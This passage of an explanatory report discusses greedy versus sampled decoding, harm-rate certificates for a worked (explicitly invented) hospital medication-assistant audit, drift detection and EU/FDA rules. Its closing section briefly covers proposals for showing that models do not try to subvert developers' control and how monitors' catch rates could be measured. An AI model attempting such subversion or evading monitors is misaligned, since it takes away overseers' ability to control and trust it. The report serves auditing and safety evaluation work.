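Greedy decoding gives far more years with no poisoned patients, but also far more years with many. An operator that can treat one or two poisoned patients but not a hundred should prefer sampling here. The problem with greedy decoding gets worse if many hospitals use the same model with the same instructions, since they would all fail on the same question and none could rely on another's system for a second opinion. Running two deterministic copies side by side doesn't help, because they always agree.

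On the other hand, repeated mistakes are easier to notice and fix. If a nurse reviews a random 1% of answers, the chance of seeing at least one of 100 identical mistakes is 63%, compared with 2% for two scattered mistakes. Once the nurse finds the repeated mistake, the operator can block that question and prevent the rest. But a weekly review would come too late if all 100 patients asked within an hour of a news report.

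### Accuracy and reasoning

Requiring deterministic decoding could also make answers worse. Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy decoding loses much of a model's reasoning ability, because a hard problem usually has several routes to the right answer and greedy decoding follows only one. They compared one greedy answer with up to 32 sampled answers on two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of yes-or-no questions. Sampling raised accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model. It raised accuracy by 3 to 12 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 10 for Mixtral-8x7B, which are not reasoning models.

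However, these figures count a problem as solved if any of the sampled answers is right. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly when sampled, and greedy decoding also gets 60% of the questions right. With 16 samples, at least one is almost certain to be correct, so the gain by this measure is about 40 points. But a patient who receives one of those samples has only a 60% chance of getting the right answer. The extra samples help only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a program that checks a calculation.

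Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, found that sampling can itself introduce errors. They took 100 arithmetic problems that Llama-3.1-8B had solved correctly with greedy decoding. At each point where the model had written a whole number, they tried other tokens and let it finish greedily. In one problem, replacing 20, the price of a pair of football boots, with 30 changed the final answer from 115, which was correct, to 105. Since they chose only problems that greedy decoding had solved, the replacements could reduce accuracy but never improve it. Still, sampling one wrong token can easily make a dose wrong too.

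Their remedy is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts where sampling would be risky. The program decodes greedily at those points and samples everywhere else. This gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than ordinary sampling, mainly at high temperatures, with little difference at 0.5 and below. Refusal-gated decoding, described earlier, applies a similar idea to refusals. A rule requiring greedy decoding throughout would forbid both methods, although either can be repeatable if the operator logs the seed.

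Neither experiment compared a single greedy answer from a reasoning model with a single sampled one, so the evidence doesn't show that the greedy answer is worse. But the repetition that greedy decoding can cause may matter more for reasoning models, because they generate thousands of reasoning tokens, which gives them more chances to get stuck in a loop. An operator considering greedy decoding should measure accuracy on its own tasks as well as harm.

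### Agents in a changing world

An agent's next action depends on what its tools return, and those results change whether or not the model samples. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in a task, and each has a 5% chance of returning something different from what it returned in the test. Even with deterministic decoding, the whole run has only a 36% chance of matching the test. After the first difference, the model is working from text the auditor never saw.

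Hydari and Iqbal suggest that an operator who wants to be able to repeat a run should keep the exact text that the model received, as the program assembled it from retrieved documents, memory, the list of tools and current policies. The operator should also keep either recorded tool outputs or snapshots of the databases and web pages that the agent used.

With these records, an investigator can replay a run by feeding the model the recorded results instead of calling the tools again, which also avoids sending a second payment. A logged seed works as well as greedy decoding for this purpose. But a replay explains only one past run, and the next customer's agent will work with a different database. For agents, requiring complete records would be much more useful than requiring greedy decoding.

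### Other ways to get the same benefits

Several other measures offer some of the benefits of greedy decoding. The table assumes that the computation itself is repeatable.

| Measure | Same question keeps its tested answer | Investigators can replay the model's output | Asking again gains nothing | Rare harmful tokens never appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
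| New seed for each request, logged | No | Yes | No | No |
| Seed calculated from the question | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truncation | No | With logged seeds | Only if the harm needs a discarded token | Only below the cut-off |
| Independent check on outputs | No | With logged seeds | Partly | No, but it blocks some harmful answers |
| Vote among several answers | Usually | With logged seeds | Mostly | They rarely decide the result |
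| Human approval | No | With logged seeds | Partly | No, but people catch some harmful answers |

An operator could use a fixed formula to calculate the seed from each question's text, so that identical questions get identical answers. This is the closest option to greedy decoding that still allows varied answers to different questions. But adding a comma produces a new seed and a fresh draw, so someone looking for a harmful answer can make thousands of trivial edits and have nearly the same chance of finding one as with ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding is harder to exploit this way because small edits often leave the most likely tokens unchanged, but the attacks by Hughes and colleagues show that it is far from immune.

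Truncation removes the least likely tokens and has almost no downside. It would fix version A above if every dangerous answer began with a token below the cut-off, but it would not help with version B, where the harmful opening is the most likely one.

An independent check is useful under any kind of decoding. If it catches 99 of every 100 harmful answers, a harm probability of 1 in 10,000 falls to 1 in a million, and someone who asks 10,000 times has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, down from 63%. As with the safety filters discussed earlier, this assumes the check doesn't always miss the same kind of harm, so it should work differently from the model. For the medical line, a program that compares every dose with a table of safe limits is better than a second copy of the model.

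The operator can go further and take the decision away from the model. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), US regulators cleared a clinician-supervised device from the company UpDoc in December 2025 that has "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". In a medical line built this way, the model would talk to the patient and work out which drug they meant, and ordinary software would look up the dose. The lookup is then repeatable, however the model samples its words. The model can still misunderstand the patient and cause the software to look up the wrong drug, so the auditor's test should concentrate on how well the model identifies the drug.

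Voting works when answers are short enough to compare, such as a dose or a yes or no. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong in the same way, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong is about 1 in 3,400. Voting also corrects the token problem in version B, where 40% of answers are harmful. A majority vote reduces this to 21% with 15 answers and to about 2% with 101. But if 60% of answers are harmful, voting makes a harmful result more likely, as greedy decoding does.

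Joshi and colleagues found that voting also reduced the accuracy lost when questions were reworded. With a vote among ten sampled answers, Claude's accuracy on the reworded questions was 85% to 91% of its accuracy on the originals, compared with 79% to 82% for greedy decoding. They present this as evidence against determinism, but a vote among ten answers sampled with fixed seeds is also deterministic. The comparison is between ten answers and one, and generating ten takes about ten times as much computation.

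Human approval gives the most protection when a person can recognise the mistake. Reviewing all 200,000 answers from the medical line at a minute each would take about 3,300 hours a year, the work of roughly two full-time nurses. Only the 2,000 answers about doses would take 33 hours to review. A nurse who sees nothing wrong for months may stop reading carefully, so the operator should occasionally insert known mistakes and record how many the nurse catches.

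### What the rules require now

The EU AI Act's article on robustness doesn't require deterministic decoding, and it never mentions temperature, seeds or identical outputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". A system that samples its outputs could meet the consistency requirement if its error rate stays the same, because the requirement applies to the level of performance, not the wording of each answer.

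Another sentence says that systems must be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". The article allows providers to achieve robustness through backups and fail-safe plans, which suggests that it is about systems that break down or go wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, similarly reads the duty as resilience against performance disruptions. A lawyer could still argue that the sentence covers random sampling, because two different answers to the same question are an inconsistency.

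Providers must also declare their systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. A sampling model's accuracy figures depend on its decoding settings, so a careful provider would declare those too. More specific expectations could come from the benchmarks and measurement methods that Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage, and there is still time to develop them before the requirements apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

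In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some that use language models. In January 2025, the FDA published a draft guidance recommending that developers give confidence intervals with all performance estimates. Its recommendations are non-binding, and MedTech Dive reported that the agency was still working through comments on the draft in April 2026.

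In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. According to the agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy changes. Neither document can therefore require deterministic decoding.

The FDA's discussion paper, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, says that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI, because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test. Greedy decoding would fix the output for each input but would not reduce the range of inputs.

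According to Innolitics, one of the ten test areas the paper proposes covers repeated runs, paraphrases, changes in input order and long conversations. A device that decodes greedily would automatically pass the repeated runs if its computation was repeatable, but it could still fail on the paraphrases. For agents, the proposed tests include whether a person has to approve irreversible actions. Both proposals test what the device does and leave the choice of decoding to the developer.

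### Which deployments a requirement would suit

The main public dispute is about engineering practice rather than law. Joshi and colleagues describe Thinking Machines as treating variation between identical requests as a bug to fix, and argue that determinism should not be the default for deployed models. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging, for checking that an update hasn't broken anything and for some scientific audits. Thinking Machines' kernels make the computation repeatable, which a sampling service with logged seeds needs as much as a greedy one does.

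Requiring deterministic output makes most sense where the input comes from a form or a menu, the output is a short decision, and people with identical cases have a right to identical treatment. Deciding benefit claims and triaging patients are good examples. Here an auditor can test a large share of the possible inputs, and a repeated mistake is easy to trace. Even in these cases, the regulator should let the operator use a fixed seed or a vote among several sampled outputs if that gives fewer errors than greedy decoding.

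Deterministic decoding brings much less benefit to services that answer free-text questions, because few questions repeat word for word. A better rule would limit the harm rate under the settings that users get, and let the operator choose greedy decoding if it helps to meet the limit. Public chat services have an extra reason to consider greedy decoding, since it stops users from getting a harmful answer by pressing "regenerate". For agents, the priority is complete records and human approval of irreversible actions. Requiring deterministic decoding makes little sense for writing and brainstorming tools, because every user who entered the same prompt would get the same suggestion.

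A general requirement would also restrict which models operators could use. Several of the newest closed models don't offer greedy decoding, so a hospital using one of them would have to switch models unless the provider added it. Suppose the closed model gives 1 dangerous answer in 100,000 when it samples, and the best available replacement gives 3 in 100,000 with greedy decoding. If the hospital's medical line gives 200,000 answers a year, complying with the requirement would raise the expected number of dangerous answers from two a year to six.

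## Writing the certificate, with a worked audit

The audit in this section and all its figures are invented. A hospital plans to use an assistant to answer its staff's medication questions, about 2 million a year. The hospital can tolerate an average of two severe errors a year, meaning wrong answers that could kill or permanently injure a patient if staff followed them. The limit is therefore one severe error per million answers.

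### From 3 million tests to 30,000

At 95% confidence, this limit requires about 3 million clean answers. The hospital has no judge model it trusts with drug questions, so pharmacists have to read every answer. At a minute each, that would take 50,000 hours. The budget covers 500 hours, or 30,000 answers.

The auditor draws 30,000 different questions at random from last quarter's records. The assistant answers them with its output check switched off, so that the test measures the model alone. The check is a separate program that compares doses and drug combinations with a table of safe limits and blocks dangerous answers. The pharmacists find no severe errors. If they never missed one, this result would show that the severe error rate is below 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to 200 severe errors a year.

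The auditor has also mixed 800 known severe errors into the answers without telling the pharmacists which they are. The pharmacists catch 640 of them, or 80%, so the bound rises to 250 errors a year. The auditor then runs the same 800 errors through the output check, which stops 792, or 99%.

| Evidence | Upper bound on the rate | Severe errors a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 clean answers, if pharmacists miss nothing | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
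| Pharmacists catch 80% of errors | 1.25 in 10,000 | 250 |
| The output check stops 99% of errors | 1.25 in a million | 2.5 |

The result is still above the limit. With 37,500 clean answers it would be exactly two errors a year, so the hospital might be tempted to pay for another 125 hours of reading and approve the assistant. But the calculation treats 80% and 99% as exact, when the auditor measured both on only 800 errors. A bound that allows for this is

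(a / s) × m,

where a is an upper bound on the rate of errors that the pharmacists would catch, s is a lower bound on the share they catch, and m is an upper bound on the share that the check misses. If the auditor gives each of these a third of the 5% error chance, a is 1.36 in 10,000, s is 76% and m is 2.05%. The bound is then 3.7 in a million, or 7.4 severe errors a year.

### What the check's 99% depends on

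The output check lowers the bound almost fiftyfold, but the evidence for it is the weakest in the audit. The assistant's 30,000 ordinary answers contained no severe errors to test it on, so the auditor had to collect the 800 test errors from automated searches, a version of the model steered towards mistakes, and the hospital's records of human prescribing errors. These may differ from the errors the assistant makes in ordinary use.

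Suppose a tenth of severe errors are normal doses of the wrong drug, which a check against safe dose limits can't detect, and the check stops 99% of the rest. It then misses 10.9% of all severe errors, and the number of errors rises from the 2.5 a year in the table to 27.

Errors that both the pharmacists and the check miss are worse, because neither test would show them. If the assistant made such an error once in 50,000 answers, the hospital would have 40 a year and the audit would not detect any of them.

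Testing the model and the check together would avoid these assumptions about the check, but it would again take 3 million answers. A precaution that needs fewer answers is to sort the known errors by kind and use the miss rate for the kind the check misses most often. This gives a valid bound for any mix of those kinds, but it doesn't cover a kind that nobody thought of. If there are four kinds with 200 errors each, and the check misses two of each kind, the final bound rises from 3.7 to about 7 in a million.

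AI developers also rely on layers of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth", which combines model alignment, sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of such layers needs the same kind of evidence as the hospital does for its check.

### The certificate and an overclaiming version

The hospital's auditor could write:

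> In November 2026, the auditor tested version 3.1 of the medication assistant on 30,000 questions, picked at random from those that hospital staff asked between July and September. The assistant sampled its answers at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95, with its live instructions and the drug database of 1 November. Pharmacists found no severe errors in the answers. Of 800 known severe errors, the pharmacists caught 640 and the output check stopped 792. With 95% confidence, fewer than 4 answers in a million contain a severe error that gets past the output check. This assumes that staff will keep asking similar questions, and that the pharmacists and the check catch the assistant's own errors as often as they caught the known ones. The certificate covers up to 500,000 answers a year, of which fewer than two, on average, would reach staff with a severe error. It does not cover questions from patients,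 conversations of more than one question or attempts to mislead the assistant. It ends on 31 May 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools, its decoding settings, the output check or the group of users.

The words "on average" matter because an assistant with a true average of two severe errors a year would still make three or more in 32% of years.

The same test could also produce a much more impressive certificate.

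| Overclaiming sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
| "The assistant is safe for hospital use." | It names no harm, rate, settings or users. |
| "It made no severe errors in 35,000 tests." | It adds 5,000 failed red-team attacks to the 30,000 random questions and ignores errors that the pharmacists missed. |
| "The output check stops 99% of errors, so fewer than three a year will reach staff." | It treats measured shares as exact and assumes that the assistant's errors resemble the known ones. |
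| "It is safer than the previous version." | It names no test on which the auditor compared the two versions. |
| "This certificate also applies to future updates." | Nobody has tested them. |

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that the company calls a model safer than its predecessor when the model scores better on a set of tests that someone built. It adds that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

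### Refusing, limiting or staging the deployment

To decide how much use to allow, the hospital can divide the number of errors it tolerates each year by the upper bound on the error rate. Two errors a year divided by 3.7 errors per million answers gives about 540,000 answers a year. If the result had been 2 million or more, the hospital could have deployed the assistant fully. Since it is lower but still useful, the hospital can limit the assistant to some of its wards.

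Without the output check, the bound of 250 errors a year would allow only 16,000 answers a year, or 44 a day, so the hospital would probably refuse to deploy the assistant. Whatever the bound, it should also refuse to deploy it if a search finds a severe error that the check repeatedly lets through, at least until someone has fixed the fault and the auditor has tested the new version.

A staged deployment starts at the volume the evidence supports and expands as evidence accumulates. To reach 2 million answers a year with the same check, the hospital needs about 111,000 clean answers in total. Pharmacists could read 1,600 randomly chosen answers a week, as the model wrote them before the check, which would take about 27 hours. If they found no severe errors, the hospital could expand to 2 million after a year.

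Improving the check could be quicker than reading more outputs. If the check had stopped all 800 known errors, the bound would have been 0.9 in a million. But if engineers improve the check by studying the eight errors it missed, the auditor will need new errors to test it on.

### When the certificate ends

New weights, new instructions or different decoding settings end the certificate, because the 30,000 clean answers came from the old configuration.

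Tools are harder to cover because if the drug database changes every week, a strict certificate would last only a week. The auditor can instead test the assistant with copies of the database from many weeks and certify it for routine updates. A new tool or database supplier would still require another audit.

A change in users is the easiest to miss, because nothing in the system changes. Suppose a new children's ward sends 5% of the questions, and the model makes a severe error in 1 in 100 of its answers to them. Even if the check stops 99% of these errors, the rest add 5 in a million to the rate, which is more than the certificate allows in total. The hospital can watch for new topics and departments, but the certificate also needs a fixed end date in case nobody notices a change.

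### Detecting a change from samples alone

If an outside company runs the model, the hospital may not know when the model changes. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for such changes that needs only the model's answers. The auditor sends the same prompts to the certified version and the current one, and a scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. The hospital could score how strongly each answer advises staff to consult a pharmacist.

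A small neural network, φ, then bets that it can tell the two sets of scores apart. It starts with a stake of 1, and after each prompt the program multiplies the stake by

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

Here b is the certified version's score and b′ is the current version's. The tolerance ε is the largest change the auditor is willing to ignore, measured as the largest average difference a network of this kind could find between the two sets of scores. The network learns only from earlier prompts, so it can't adjust a bet after seeing the result.

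If the behaviour has changed by no more than ε, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the auditor raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the network's bets increased the stake by 10% on every prompt, it would reach 20 after 32 prompts. In practice, the gains vary and some bets lose.

The guarantee holds at every point, so the auditor can check the stake after each prompt and stop at any time without the problem of repeated checks described earlier. Starting a new test every month would bring that problem back, since the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 46%, compared with at most 5% for a single test that runs all year.

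Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples per test, they detected almost 80% of the changes even for the versions closest to the original. When they compared each original model with itself using different seeds, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. In a test of translation quality, they compared Llama 3 with a much better translator and detected the difference within 100 samples in nearly all of the 32 runs.

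They also trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and with a low tolerance the test detected every one in all 24 runs. The most toxic version was trained on tasks such as describing computer code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that an update is harmless just because its purpose has nothing to do with medication.

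The test can give a reason to suspend a certificate but not to renew one. If an update raised the rate of severe errors from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, 2,000 prompts would still have an 82% chance of producing none. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

The hospital should decide before release what would make it withdraw the assistant, because agreeing on a threshold will be harder after an accident. At 500,000 answers a year, the certificate allows an average of 0.5 severe errors a quarter to reach staff. The hospital could investigate every such error and withdraw the assistant if three occur in one quarter. An assistant exactly at the certified limit would reach that threshold in 1.4% of quarters, while one with ten times that error rate would reach it in 88%.

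That assumes staff report every error. If they notice only half, the chance of withdrawing the worse assistant within a quarter falls from 88% to 46%.

Errors that the check blocks give a faster warning because they are much more common. Before the check, the audit allows up to 1.8 severe errors in 10,000 answers, or about 22 a quarter. If pharmacists confirm 35 or more severe errors among the blocked answers in one quarter, the model is almost certainly worse than the certificate claims. An assistant at the limit would have less than a 1% chance of producing so many. The hospital could make this a second trigger for withdrawal, even if no error has reached staff.

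After a withdrawal, staff would go back to asking a pharmacist directly. The hospital therefore has to keep enough pharmacists available to take over.

### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) wouldn't apply to the hospital. Its safety chapter is for developers of the most capable general-purpose models and covers large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may choose other ways to comply with the EU AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since 2 August 2026. The table compares the hospital's certificate with the code, including the definitions and update rules reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

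| Hospital's certificate | EU code |
|---|---|
| A rate of severe errors | An estimate of probability and severity, which can be a word such as "moderate" |
| 30,000 questions and 800 known errors | No minimum number; "large enough sample sizes" is one example of how to show rigour |
| 95% confidence | A safety margin that allows for uncertainty, with no set confidence level |
| A list of changes that end the certificate | The foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold |
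| An end date after six months | A new report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Numerical triggers for withdrawal | A duty to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" if the risk isn't acceptable |

The code has stricter requirements for changes and incidents than for rates. If a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the model's safety justification, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It must report a death linked to the model within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, and serious harm to someone's health within 15 days.

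Developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. These samples help officials understand what a test looked like. They can't confirm a low harm rate, because five clean outputs are compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

Leaving out numerical limits makes some sense for the dangers the code covers. Nobody can draw a random sample of future attempts to build a weapon, so a precise rate could be misleading. For common and measurable harms such as a wrong dose, a regulator could reasonably ask for the rate, the number of tests and the confidence level.

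### What developers report

Developers have begun to write safety cases, structured arguments that the risk from a system is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) proposes four claims that developers should be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert their control:

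- training did not reward subversion;
- strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it;
- the model never attempted it during use inside the company;
- monitors would detect subversive reasoning.

None of the four claims includes a rate, but the third and fourth together could support one. If monitors that catch 80% of attempts reviewed a million independent sessions and found none, the rate of attempts would be below 3.75 per million sessions. The word "never" is hard to interpret without the number of sessions and the monitors' catch rate.

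The same is true of a 0% result in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. Such a result, like the one described earlier for GPT-6 Astra, is consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8% if it comes from 50 runs, but only up to 0.06% if it comes from 5,000.

Some release decisions depend on what a model can do rather than how often it causes harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards before release. Tests of ability often count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, records tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that used five attempts. Five attempts may be enough to show that a model can do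 something, but are far too few to rule out rare behaviour.

Replaying real conversations, as described earlier, is the closest developers have come to a certificate with checkable numbers. Williams and colleagues suggest publishing the forecasts in system cards, along with the rates developers later measure in real use, so that outsiders can see how accurate the earlier forecasts were. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers replaying alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, and discusses where each method falls short.

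In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Embedded assessors could measure a monitor's catch rate much as the hospital's auditor measured the pharmacists', by hiding known cases among real sessions and counting how many the monitor catches.
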